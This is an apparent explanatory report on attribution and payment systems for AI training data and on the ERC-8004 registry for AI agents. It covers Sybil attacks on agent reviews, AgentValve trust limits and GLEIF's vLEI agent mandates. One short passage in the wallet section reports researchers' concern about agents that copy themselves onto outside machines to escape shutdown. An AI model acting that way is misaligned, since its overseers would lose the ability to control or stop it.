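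Exact matching detects shared wording rather than influence on the model. If the model learned from the nurse how often to change a dressing but explains it in different words, nothing matches and she earns nothing. If the answer contains a stock phrase such as "consult your doctor if symptoms persist", thousands of contributors match, though the model learned nothing from any of them. Contributors who understand the method therefore have a reason to upload a lot of boilerplate. Matching is more convincing for long, unusual passages, where it shows that a contributor's words reached the answer.

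The score in OpenLedger's *Data Attribution Pipeline* includes the contributor's reputation as well as the data's effect on training. Counting reputation may help keep out low-quality data, which OpenLedger also plans to penalise, but it could mean that two people who upload the same record are paid differently for it.

OpenLedger's users pay for answers in its token, OPEN, and each contributor's share is bound to be small. Suppose an answer costs one cent and 30% of that is split among 100,000 contributors. The average contributor gets three millionths of a cent and would need about 33 million answers to earn a dollar. Even at Hedera's price of under a tenth of a cent per message, recording each payment would cost far more than the payment itself, so a workable system has to add up credits off the ledger and pay them out periodically.

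Attribution is easier when a system looks up documents as it answers. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, argued in July 2026 that AI systems have evolved in ways that support attribution since the first chatbots, which only passed questions to a fixed model. A system that retrieves the nurse's page before it answers can log the retrieval and pay her for it without an influence function. The log doesn't show whether the page changed the answer, and it leaves out whatever the model learned in training, but anyone using it to calculate her payment would get the same total.

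### Tests on language models

The direct way to test an attribution method is to remove an example, retrain the model and check whether its answer changes as predicted. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that doing this repeatedly takes too much computation for large language models, so researchers also judge the methods by how well they perform practical tasks, such as selecting good training data. A compromise is to train many models on random subsets of the data and check whether the attribution scores predict how their outputs differ, but this still requires many training runs.

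*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared existing data attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing a fact to its source. No method was best at all three. Simpler techniques were competitive, so using a more elaborate method involved trade-offs, and the rankings shifted with the details of each test.

A later paper, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), reports that BM25, a formula search engines use to rank documents by shared keywords, beat the gradient methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others. This is a problem for anyone who wants to divide money by influence. BM25 uses no information about the model or its training. If it can trace facts as well as an influence function, then either the influence function detects little beyond shared words or the test can't distinguish the two methods.

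*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that makes two altered copies of the model, one nudged toward the model's answer and the other away from it. The method measures the error of both copies on each training example and ranks the examples by the size of the difference. This avoids computing the Hessian, but each answer requires two measurements for every example in the training set. The ranking also ignores the direction of the difference, so it finds influential examples without separating helpful from harmful ones.

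Because the methods disagree, whoever picks one has power over the payments. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could select whichever method supports their claim about influence, even after other methods had failed to support it. A blockchain can partly prevent this. If the platform publishes the code that computes the scores and records its hash on the chain before any money comes in, it cannot quietly switch methods once it sees who would be paid. A written contract that names the method would give much the same protection to contributors who can afford to enforce it.

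Contributors would also need to check that the platform ran the method properly, which is hard without the platform's computing power. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes an exchange of questions and answers that lets a party with little computing power catch a stronger one reporting false scores. The checker still has to retrain the model several times, but the number of retrainings does not grow with the dataset. A group of contributors could pay for this for a small specialised model of the kind OpenLedger hosts, but they could not afford even one retraining of a leading general-purpose model.

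The safest way to set royalties may be to avoid measuring the data's influence. *MM-Food-100K* (2025) presents 100,000 annotated food pictures and a blockchain-anchored ledger that links each contribution to a wallet. Its design calculates royalties from the releases, training runs and licences that include a picture. Contributors can check those numbers if buyers report their training runs honestly.

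### Licensing contracts and pay-per-crawl

The blockchain still adds a public record of who offered which licence and when, and an automatic way to divide payments. Creative Commons already provides most of the licence record. The nurse can put a standard licence on her page with a line of text and some code that search engines read. If she later deletes the line, a developer who relied on it may struggle to prove it was there, and a timestamped entry on Story would protect the developer.

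Large publishers have little use for either function. When a news company licenses its archive to an AI developer, two known parties sign one contract, usually for a fixed sum, and a court can enforce it. They don't need a smart contract to divide the payment.

Supporters have a better case when many contributors in different countries are each owed a little, because opening accounts for them and sending small bank transfers can cost more than they are owed. Kled and Trace deal with contributors like these. But a central company can also make such payments. Shutterstock, a stock-photo agency, has licensed pictures to OpenAI for training and in 2022 set up a fund to share such income with its photographers, who have to trust the agency's accounting.

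Allen and colleagues reviewed the blockchain markets for data and models and found little besides payment that decentralisation had clearly changed. Grass, which pays people to let it collect web pages through their internet connections, and Hivemapper, which buys dashcam footage, set their own payment formulas. Other markets, including one on Story, let sellers choose their own prices. Ordinary online markets use both kinds of pricing. A ledger also does not stop buyers from passing on the data they receive. Allen and colleagues suggest letting buyers train on the data only inside a trusted execution environment, where the protection comes from the chip rather than the ledger.

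Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, charges for access to the page instead. It began testing this system, called pay-per-crawl, in July 2025. A site's owner sets a price per request. When an AI company's crawler (the program that collects web pages) asks for a page, Cloudflare replies with a "payment required" message that states the price. If the crawler repeats the request with a promise to pay, it receives the page, and Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money to the owner. Crawlers sign their requests, so one company can't charge its requests to another.

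Cloudflare's system keeps the nurse's page closed until the crawler pays, which Story can't do. But Cloudflare pays whoever controls the website, so a site that copied her guide would collect the fee for it. A crawler can also pose as an ordinary reader, and one payment buys a copy that the developer can train on indefinitely. Cloudflare is the sole operator, sees all the traffic and could change its terms. Most site owners would probably accept these drawbacks to be able to block access to the page.

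### Buyers, contributors and the state of both projects

OpenLedger raised $8 million from investors and opened its main network on November 18, 2025, according to The Block's *Polychain-backed OpenLedger launches OPEN mainnet for AI data attribution and creator payments* (2025). The launch included token rewards for contributors. On the earlier test network, people could earn by running OpenLedger's software, even as a browser extension, and by referring others, so the number of participants doesn't show how much demand there was for their data. The fees that outside users have paid for answers and the share that reached contributors would be more useful figures.

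Story's successor has published larger but inconsistent numbers. Its June announcement, Brave New Coin's *The DATA Foundation Launches to Tackle AI’s Multi-Billion Dollar Training Data Bottleneck* (2026), reported that the launch registered 1.5 billion records from Kled's users. In October the company reported more than 250 million contributions since launch and over 3 million new receipts a day. At that rate, registering 1.5 billion would take more than 16 months. The June figure may have counted records that Kled held and planned to register, or one receipt may cover several records.

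Both totals measure supply, and people readily upload data when they hope to be paid. A sale would be much better evidence, because an AI company that pays for data based on a Trace record is a relying party. No major AI developer appears to have said publicly that it buys data through Trace or OpenLedger. Investors are still interested in the broader idea. *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a new company with 50 times the money OpenLedger had raised.

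Story's own blockchain is closing. Chowdhary (2026), in *Sui pays $30M as DATA Network leaves its own chain*, reported in October that the network was moving to Sui, a larger blockchain, and that the Sui Foundation was investing $30 million. The files will go to Walrus, a storage system tied to Sui. The move may well be good for users, since a bigger chain is harder to attack and more likely to last. But Story had offered creators a permanent public record, and the main network that held it lasted less than two years.

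Retiring a chain does not make its old entries false, but their value depends on someone continuing to run the computers or moving the entries over intact. Story's users now depend on the DATA Foundation for this. The nurse would be wise to keep her own copy of the guide and the registration, along with a timestamp from an authority independent of Story.

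## Registering AI agents on Ethereum: ERC-8004

An AI agent that buys and licenses work on its own, as Story's designers expected, will often meet sellers it knows nothing about. Suppose a hospital's agent wants the nurse's wound-care guide in Portuguese, and an unfamiliar agent offers to translate it for 40 cents. The hospital's agent doesn't know who runs the translator, whether it has translated anything before, or whether it will take the money and send back nonsense, and the purchase is too small for an employee to check.

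The common agent protocols don't solve this problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a program list the tools it offers, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a card describing its skills and accept tasks from other agents. Allen and colleagues point out that such a card contains only the agent's own claims, so someone else still has to vouch for them.

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard titled "Trustless Agents", provides public registers that any agent can consult before dealing with an unfamiliar party. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask (which makes a cryptocurrency wallet), the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and its contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

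### Paying a stranger through x402

The standard leaves payment to other systems, and the best known is x402. Like Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, it answers a request with "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers included for paid content and that browsers hardly ever used. The purchase of the translation would go like this:

1. The hospital's agent asks the translator's server for the translation.
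2. The server replies with the code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay 40 cents in USDC, a token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the dollar. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. The agent pays no transaction fee, and a one-time number in the authorisation prevents anyone from using it twice.

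Allen and colleagues write that earlier attempts at tiny web payments failed because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can instead apply a spending policy that its owner set once. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402 handled more than 160 million payments in the year before June 2026.

The payment is final once it settles, even if the translation is bad. Circle can freeze USDC, and does so when sanctions require it, but x402 has no step for judging the work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore treats the two systems as complements, with x402 letting an agent pay and registries like ERC-8004's helping the other side decide whether to trust it.

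### What a wallet does for an agent

A wallet doesn't make an AI agent autonomous, though sellers of "agentic wallets" often claim it does because the agent can then earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim among their field's misconceptions. In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. In blockchain, an autonomous program is one that outsiders can't tamper with or shut down. A wallet doesn't make an agent more intelligent, and whoever runs the agent's server can still switch it off.

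The wallet lets the agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but ordinary payment services can do that too.

Allen and colleagues worry about agents that nobody can shut down, for example because they have copied themselves onto machines outside their owner's control. A wallet would help such an agent rent servers, but it would avoid shutdown by copying itself. The wallet also complicates the law. US financial rules apply mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that only pays other agents may never make such an exchange. If no person directs its payments, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible, which is one reason other projects tie agents to a legally registered owner.

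### The three registries

ERC-8004 consists of three smart contracts, with a separate copy on each blockchain that uses the standard. The contracts store little data and link to files kept elsewhere, which saves money.

| Registry | On the blockchain | In outside files | Who may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token, its owner, a link to the agent's file, and optional details such as a payment address | Name, description, service addresses, registrations on other chains | Anyone may register an agent; only the owner or a delegate may change the entry |
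| Reputation | The agent, the reviewer's address, a number and two labels | Details of the task, proof of payment | Anyone except the agent's owner or a delegate |
| Validation | A hash of the work, the chosen validator and a result from 0 to 100 | Inputs and outputs, the validator's evidence | The owner or a delegate requests a check; the named validator answers |

The identity token is a non-fungible token (NFT), the kind people also use for digital art, so existing wallets can hold and transfer it. The owner can keep the token in an offline wallet and give the agent a different key for daily payments. A thief who steals the payment key then doesn't get the identity, as the blockchain software company Ethernal explains. This avoids part of the problem with long-lived keys that Sigstore was designed to remove.

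The token holds little information about the agent. The registry records where the agent's file is, and if the file is on an ordinary website, the owner can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Files on IPFS, a storage network, can't be changed this way because their addresses are computed from their contents. The owner can also replace a good translation model with a cheap one at the same web address, or sell the token along with its old reviews. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should tie together the operator, the service address, the software version, the wallet's authority, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. ERC-8004, by contrast, allows an agent to register without a file.

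*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), in its first draft, required each agent to publish its card on a web domain, but users had to check that the domain matched the entry. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, replaced the domain with the token. In that version, reviewers gave scores from 0 to 100, and the agent had to sign a permission before a customer could review it. The deployed contract has dropped both rules. A dishonest agent can no longer block a customer's review by withholding permission, but a stranger who never used the agent can now review it too.

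The contract calculates an overall score on request instead of storing one. A program supplies a list of reviewers, and the contract averages their ratings. The hospital's agent therefore has to know which reviewers to trust before it requests the translator's score.

Through the validation registry, the translator's owner could ask a third party to check the work. This validator might repeat the job with a deposit at stake, verify a cryptographic proof or a chip's attestation, or be a trusted judge. Since the owner chooses the validator, the buyer still has to decide whether it is any good.

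Another problem with checking agents this way, which also affects EQTY Lab's product, is that a buyer learns nothing from an attested hash without knowing what the code does, and companies keep their code secret. Allen and colleagues, who describe this problem, suggest that a language model inside a trusted execution environment could read the secret code and publish a verdict tied to the code's hash. They leave open whether the model would catch code written to fool it.

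The validation registry was not yet in use in late November 2026. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026), a web page with a running count of registrations, still listed it as "in development". Quicknode, which provides access to blockchains, documents three contract addresses on each of several test networks, and the third is apparently this registry.

### The case for an open registry

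On a market owned by a company, the company decides who may sell, keeps the ratings and can remove a seller together with its history. A translator with 10,000 good reviews on one market starts with none on another. Under ERC-8004, no company controls the list of agents, and any website or program can use the same reviews. Ethereum's official account said the standard would let AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers", according to CryptoSlate.

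The registry's second advantage is that smart contracts can read it before they pay, which a blockchain supports better than a signed database does. A smart contract holding the hospital's 40 cents could look up the ratings from reviewers the hospital trusts and withhold payment if the ratings are too low. Ratings on an ordinary website can reach a smart contract only through an oracle, which the hospital would also have to trust.

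Supporters also defend ERC-8004's lack of an overall score. They argue that scoring services could compete to interpret the same reviews, each with its own way of spotting fakes, as search engines compete to rank the same web pages. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) adds that each project had built its own identity system before ERC-8004 gave them a shared one. Nobody can pay a platform to delete a bad review, although its writer can withdraw it.

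Wüst and Gervais's test supports an open blockchain here, as it did for Gensyn's market of strangers.

Allen and colleagues object that a public registry doesn't make the claims in it accurate. Reputation also favours agents that are already established. Some harm, such as a leak of private data, is hard to trace, so bad agents may keep good records. The practical remedies usually involve appointing trusted authorities, which brings back gatekeepers.

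### What the registrations contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, tested how the registries work in practice. They collected the registrations and reviews on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the contracts' launch to May 13, 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and compared the reviews with payment records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
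|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations (7%) are for agents with a valid file that names a service. The classification required only that the file be retrievable and declare a service, so some of the services' web addresses may never have worked. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes these agents as having a "live" service endpoint, meaning a web address where another program can reach them.

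Evidence from October 2026 suggests that many registered agents can't be reached. ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents, contacted 2,579 computers that host registered agents, and 683 (26%) answered. Another 17,115 agents were on hosts that did not respond. These figures cover more blockchains and a later date than Xiong and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results can't simply be multiplied together.

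A valid file is also weak evidence that an agent works. On BNB Smart Chain, where most files are valid, someone registered tens of thousands of agents from one template. The description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain. They make up half of all registrations with a usable description on the three blockchains. Owners who left the file blank seldom filled it in later. Of those who did, 92% on Ethereum and 93% on BNB Smart Chain did so within a day.

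### Who holds the registrations

The 50 accounts that received the most tokens on each of the three chains accounted for 48,260 registrations, or 28% of the total. Some of these accounts belong to platforms, so this doesn't mean that 150 people run all those agents. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. The project Olas keeps 605 tokens in one contract, each linked to a different service. Xiong and colleagues could identify the platforms behind only some of the large accounts. One unlabelled address on Ethereum received 2,500 tokens, and another on BNB Smart Chain received 3,200.

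OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, looked only at Ethereum, over a slightly longer period that ended on June 9, 2026. Owners with more than 250 agents each held about 40% of the roughly 34,000 agents. About 95% of agents had no clients, and only 35 had more than four. Bulk registration can't fully explain this inactivity, because 94% of the agents that weren't registered in bulk were inactive too. Ordinary accounts wrote most of the reviews, and agents rarely reviewed other agents.

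Readers of OB-David's post reasonably objected that the reviews may show only a small part of agents' activity, because agents do most of their work off the blockchain and fees discourage people from recording it on Ethereum. OB-David agreed that these limits were significant and noted that Base had far more reviews. But Base is also where Xiong and colleagues flagged the largest share of reviewers as fake.

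The other small study of Ethereum, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, reached a similar conclusion. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports their finding that early adoption consisted largely of registrations with little activity behind them, and that a small subset of agents supplied most of the richer evidence.

### Why a single review can set the score

Xiong and colleagues found several reasons not to average the reviews, which would be the simplest way to use them. Reviewers use different scales and measure different things: some rate from 0 to 5, others rate from 0 to 100, and some post a yes or no, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, both rating scales appear under the same label, "review". If one customer gives the translator 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, the average is 45, even though both ratings are high.

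The contract also accepts very large review values, so an attacker can move an agent's average from m to any target t with one review. If the agent has n existing reviews, the value needed is (n + 1)t − nm. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

A limit of 100 per review would stop that attack, but an owner could still raise an agent's average with enough fake reviews. If the translator has four reviews averaging 80, four fake reviews of 100 would raise its average to 90, since (4 × 80 + 4 × 100) / 8 = 90. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent on each chain needed only one fake review to reach 90.

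Writing a review costs only the network's transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues measured the median fee, from which the price of 1,000 fake reviews follows:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| 1,000 reviews | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

An attacker who wants each review to come from a different wallet must first send every wallet a little money for fees, which takes one more transaction per wallet. On Base, the fee that is supposed to keep out spam is about a quarter of a cent.

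The contract does not require evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each chain had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of the reviewers on Base had never made the type of payment x402 uses. The share without a relevant payment could only be higher, because the test counted payments to any agent and even unrelated transfers of the same type.

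### Finding the fake reviewers

Opening a blockchain account is free, but a new account needs a little of the chain's currency to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues traced who had sent each reviewer this initial currency, and who had funded the sender. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including on different blockchains, and flagged these groups as suspected Sybils.

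| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder suggests, but does not prove, that wallets have the same owner. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay out to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may set up wallets for all its users. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding by smart contracts, but this would not remove exchanges, which typically pay from ordinary accounts. The test also misses an attacker who funds each wallet from a different exchange.

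The test may have flagged some actual customers. Of the 770 reviews on Base that cited a payment, 713 (92.6%) came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for reviews with no evidence. Yet most of the payments were real, because 668 of the reviews refer to USDC transfers into a single escrow contract. But the operators may instead have paid their own agents to make the reviews look genuine.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence that many of the reviews do not come from separate customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers linked to one funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the reviews on that chain, and 73% of the scores were exactly 70. ASPERN's later, larger count shows the same concentration, though it did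 not check who funded the reviewers. Ten addresses had written 42% of 735,701 ratings, and four in five rated agents had exactly one reviewer.

The suspect reviews do the most harm on Ethereum, where they favour the agents buyers are most likely to consider. There, 81% of agents with a valid file and a declared service had received suspect reviews. Removing these reviews lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents with enough other reviews to recalculate a score. On BNB Smart Chain the suspect reviews had mostly lowered scores, and on Base they were spread over all kinds of agents, including 11,618 with no file.

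Some of this activity may come from people hoping to qualify for an "airdrop", the free tokens that cryptocurrency projects sometimes give early users, rather than from attempts to deceive buyers. *Web3 x AI Agents* finds two patterns of inflated registration. In one, many wallets register a single agent each, which fits people seeking airdrops. In the other, a few wallets register dozens. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second pattern.

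### How much money depends on the scores

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of an attack with what the agents on Base earn. Where they could match payments to a single agent, the median agent had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74. Moving a score past 90 costs $0.0027, or 1/259 of the median, so an attacker could profit from very small sales. However, little money has passed through these agents. The matching left out payments to shared wallets and through escrow, so the true amounts are higher.

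It is less clear whether any buyer consults the scores. Xiong and colleagues left to future work the question of whether manipulated ratings have cost anybody money. ASPERN counted 572,437 addresses that had paid an agent, of which 339,663 had paid only once. It could identify only 1,080 of all the payers as agents. The rest may be unregistered agents, ordinary users or automated scripts. Payment totals for x402 are also uncertain, because on the blockchain an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way.

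### Why the totals differ

Published counts of registered agents range from about 170,000 to more than a million, mainly because registration sped up during 2026. The counts also cover different blockchains and apply different tests to the registration files.

| Source | Date | Registrations | With a usable file | Test for a usable file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | May 13, 2026 | 173,473 | About 98,000 (57%) | Follows the standard's format |
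| ASPERN | October 21, 2026 | 941,317 | 203,619 (22%) | Has a readable card |
| Lehmann | November 22, 2026 | 1,172,447 | 87,754 (7.5%) | Link is valid and leads to a file |

Xiong and colleagues counted registrations on three blockchains. Lehmann's page names Ethereum and 11 others but leaves out BNB Smart Chain, where templates produced most of the valid files in May. That omission probably explains much of the fall in the share of valid files from 57% to 7.5%. Without BNB Smart Chain, Xiong and colleagues' data contain 83,328 registrations and about 23,000 valid files. Lehmann's November figures cover ten more blockchains and include about 14 times as many registrations and four times as many valid files. Lehmann calls the registrations without valid files "slop" and gives their share as 91.70%, although the counts on the page work out to 92.5%.

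Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 registrations by October 2026, well below ASPERN's count for that month. They probably used an earlier count or a tracker that covers fewer blockchains. ASPERN also counts 703,467 owners, who average about 1.3 registrations each, so much of the recent growth seems to come from wallets that registered a single agent.

All the counts are of tokens, so an agent on three blockchains counts three times. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link an agent's entries on different blockchains, a developer describes having one agent with three identities, three scores and no proof on any blockchain that they belong together. An agent's reputation therefore carries over between websites that read the same blockchain, but not between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents reviewed on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found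 almost no correlation (0.05).

### Proposed repairs and the authors' response

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide inactive entries from searches.
2. Give every label a unit, a range and a direction, so that programs know which numbers they can compare.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer counts. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
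4. Require evidence of a real transaction, or at least show which reviews have it.
5. Make influence more expensive as more money depends on a score, for example with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
6. Group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

The first two would be easy to adopt and would remove much of the confusion. The others would make cheating harder but wouldn't end it. A median resists one extreme value, but an attacker can outvote four honest reviews with five fake ones, which would cost less than two cents on Base. A seller can also pay its own agent through a second wallet and get the money back, less the fees, so a payment doesn't prove that the customer is real. Verified identity would work better, but someone would have to verify the identities. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested any of these changes.

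The standard's proposers warn in the Ethereum draft that a Sybil attack could inflate the reputation of fake agents. They describe the standard's contribution as making signals public in a common format, and they left other services to judge which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues sent the proposers their findings and revised their paper after receiving comments. In the October 2026 version, they accept that the proposers deliberately left scoring open, but argue that the services meant to do it have not yet appeared. One project, Helixa, calculates its own score for agents on Base, but that helps only buyers who use Helixa.

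A conventional marketplace already makes several of these fixes, since it can close fake accounts and accept reviews only from people who paid through it. In exchange, buyers have to trust the operator to be honest. A witnessed log could show that the operator had not deleted reviews, but someone the marketplaces refuse to list would still have good reason to prefer the open registry.

### Limiting the loss with AgentValve

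Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, addresses fake reviews by replacing the public score with limits on how much each agent will risk on another. It allows a payment only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller.

Suppose the hospital's agent trusts a university's agent for up to $10, and the university's agent trusts the translator for up to $10. To buy the 40-cent translation, the hospital's agent submits this path to a smart contract. The contract checks that each link has at least 40 cents free, pays the translator and reserves 40 cents on both links. What happens next depends on the hospital's verdict:

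- If it is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved amounts and gives the hospital a new direct link to the translator worth 40 cents.
- If it is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the contract only frees the reserved amounts.
- If it is dissatisfied, both links permanently shrink by 40 cents.

Fake accounts don't help a fraudster much here. If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to the fraudster's accounts, those agents have at most $20 at risk at any time. The fraudster can create 10,000 more accounts that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two links.

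A fraudster could also attack as a buyer, by paying honest sellers and then complaining about them to destroy the trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of a path. With a limit of four links, an attacker who pays honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust among honest agents, or three times the payment.

New sellers have no links, so AgentValve relies on "TrustRoots", agents that it assumes to be honest. A newcomer pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link from a TrustRoot worth the same amount. A fraudster who pays $20 to enter can therefore put only $20 at risk until honest customers extend more trust. A patient fraudster could do good work for months, build up links and then cheat everyone at once, but the system caps the loss at the trust the fraudster has earned.

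Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a local copy of Ethereum, using a graph built from 2026 transactions and some artificial data. The limit on losses held with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which would add between a tenth and a half to the price of the 40-cent translation. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the fee. Deciding who chooses the TrustRoots is harder, because a dishonest TrustRoot could extend trust to fraudsters, and whoever appoints TrustRoots would have some of the power that ERC-8004 was supposed to take away from gatekeepers.

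Escrow is a simpler protection that agents on Base already use. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, the buyer's money goes into a shared contract, which pays the seller if the job succeeds and refunds the buyer if it fails or expires. ASPERN has counted 412,718 agent-to-agent jobs on Base. Escrow reduces the need for reputation because the seller can't simply take the money. But someone still has to decide whether the work, such as a Portuguese translation, is good enough, so the protocol lets the parties name an evaluator whose judgement they have to trust.

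The hospital can also limit its losses without anyone else's cooperation. Allen and colleagues recommend spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents that hold cryptocurrency, because a bad reputation forms only after the harm, and nobody can reverse the payment. With a cap of $20 a day, the hospital's agent could hire a bad translator fifty times before the contract stopped it.

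## Identifying the organisation behind an agent: the verifiable LEI and signed web requests

A spending cap limits what the hospital can lose to a bad translator, but it doesn't help the hospital work out whom to hold responsible. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, argues that the law already assigns responsibility well enough when an agent makes a deal, but that businesses lack a fast way to prove which organisation an agent belongs to and who authorised it. Kech runs the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which offers one such proof, based on company records. The main alternative ties an agent to a web domain.

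### From a company number to a signed credential

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation. Birch traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators couldn't readily tell which institutions were exposed to one another (*The Know-Your-Business Business*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up GLEIF in 2014 to run the system. Accredited issuers assign the codes, and each code leads to a public record of the organisation's legal name, address, registration and parent companies. The holder must renew the record every year.

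Anyone can copy an LEI, so quoting one does not prove a link to the organisation it identifies. The verifiable LEI (vLEI), an international standard since 2024, is a credential, meaning a signed digital statement that its holder can show to others. GLEIF signs a credential for each approved issuer, the issuer signs one for each company, and further credentials name the people who hold particular roles there.

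The chain of vLEI credentials currently ends with people. GLEIF's discussion paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an "agent mandate credential" that would extend the chain to software, but GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's format.

### One purchase, signature by signature

Suppose the hospital wants its agent to reorder wound dressings. Under GLEIF's proposal, the signatures would build up like this:

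1. GLEIF signs a credential that approves an issuer.
2. The issuer checks the hospital's LEI record and the people who represent the hospital, then signs a credential that ties the LEI to the hospital's key.
3. With the hospital's authorisation, the issuer signs a credential stating that a particular person is the finance director.
4. The finance director signs the agent's mandate. It might cover medical supplies from named sellers, up to $2,000 an order and $10,000 a month, until the end of the year. The agent has its own key, which a record signed by both sides links to the director's.
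5. The agent prepares an order for $1,800, signs the payment instruction and attaches the whole chain.

In GLEIF's example, a payment provider follows the signatures back to GLEIF, confirms that none of the credentials has been revoked, and compares the order with the mandate. The agent never holds the hospital's bank password, because the provider keeps the account details. The seller could run the same checks before shipping to learn the hospital's legal name and where it is registered, which it would need to sue over an unpaid bill. The hospital's agent could ask for the seller's chain of credentials in return.

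The provider still has to decide whether to pay at that moment. For example, the seller may have been added to a sanctions list that morning, which the finance director could not have written into the mandate. GLEIF therefore wants separate software, a "policy engine", to test each payment against current conditions. GLEIF lists five parties that could run the engine, including the buyer's bank, the payment network and the buyer itself, but does not choose between them.

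The choice matters for the monthly limit because the mandate states the $10,000 limit but doesn't record how much the agent has already spent. If the agent uses two payment providers and each counts only its own payments, it could spend $20,000 without either noticing. A bank can keep the total if it handles all of the hospital's payments. A smart contract can also keep the total, and this is the best case for using a blockchain in the scheme, since Bitcoin's consensus rule exists to prevent a similar problem, people spending the same coin twice.

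### Withdrawing an agent's authority

The finance director can revoke the mandate at any time, and the next provider to check will find the revocation in a log. If the director leaves, the issuer revokes the role credential, and every mandate that depends on it should fail. This is safe but inconvenient, because the successor has to authorise all the agents again.

A revocation takes effect only when the checker next looks for it. GLEIF estimates that verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the checker already has the latest keys and revocation data, and several seconds if it has to fetch them. Busy providers will therefore keep copies of this data. If a provider refreshes its copy every hour, a thief with the agent's key could place orders for up to an hour after the director revokes the mandate, although the monthly limit would still apply.

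GLEIF also worries that checking could cost more than a very small payment is worth. That seems unlikely for the 40-cent translation, since even five seconds on a server that rents for $1 an hour costs about a seventh of a cent. The delay would be more of a nuisance than the expense.

Two other gaps are more serious. First, GLEIF has not settled whether an agent may pass part of its authority to another agent, which large teams of agents would need to do. Second, the mandate doesn't prove that the software using the key is the version the director approved. An intruder who replaced the model but kept the key would pass every check. Chip attestations like those EQTY Lab collects could narrow this second gap.

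### Whether the vLEI uses a blockchain

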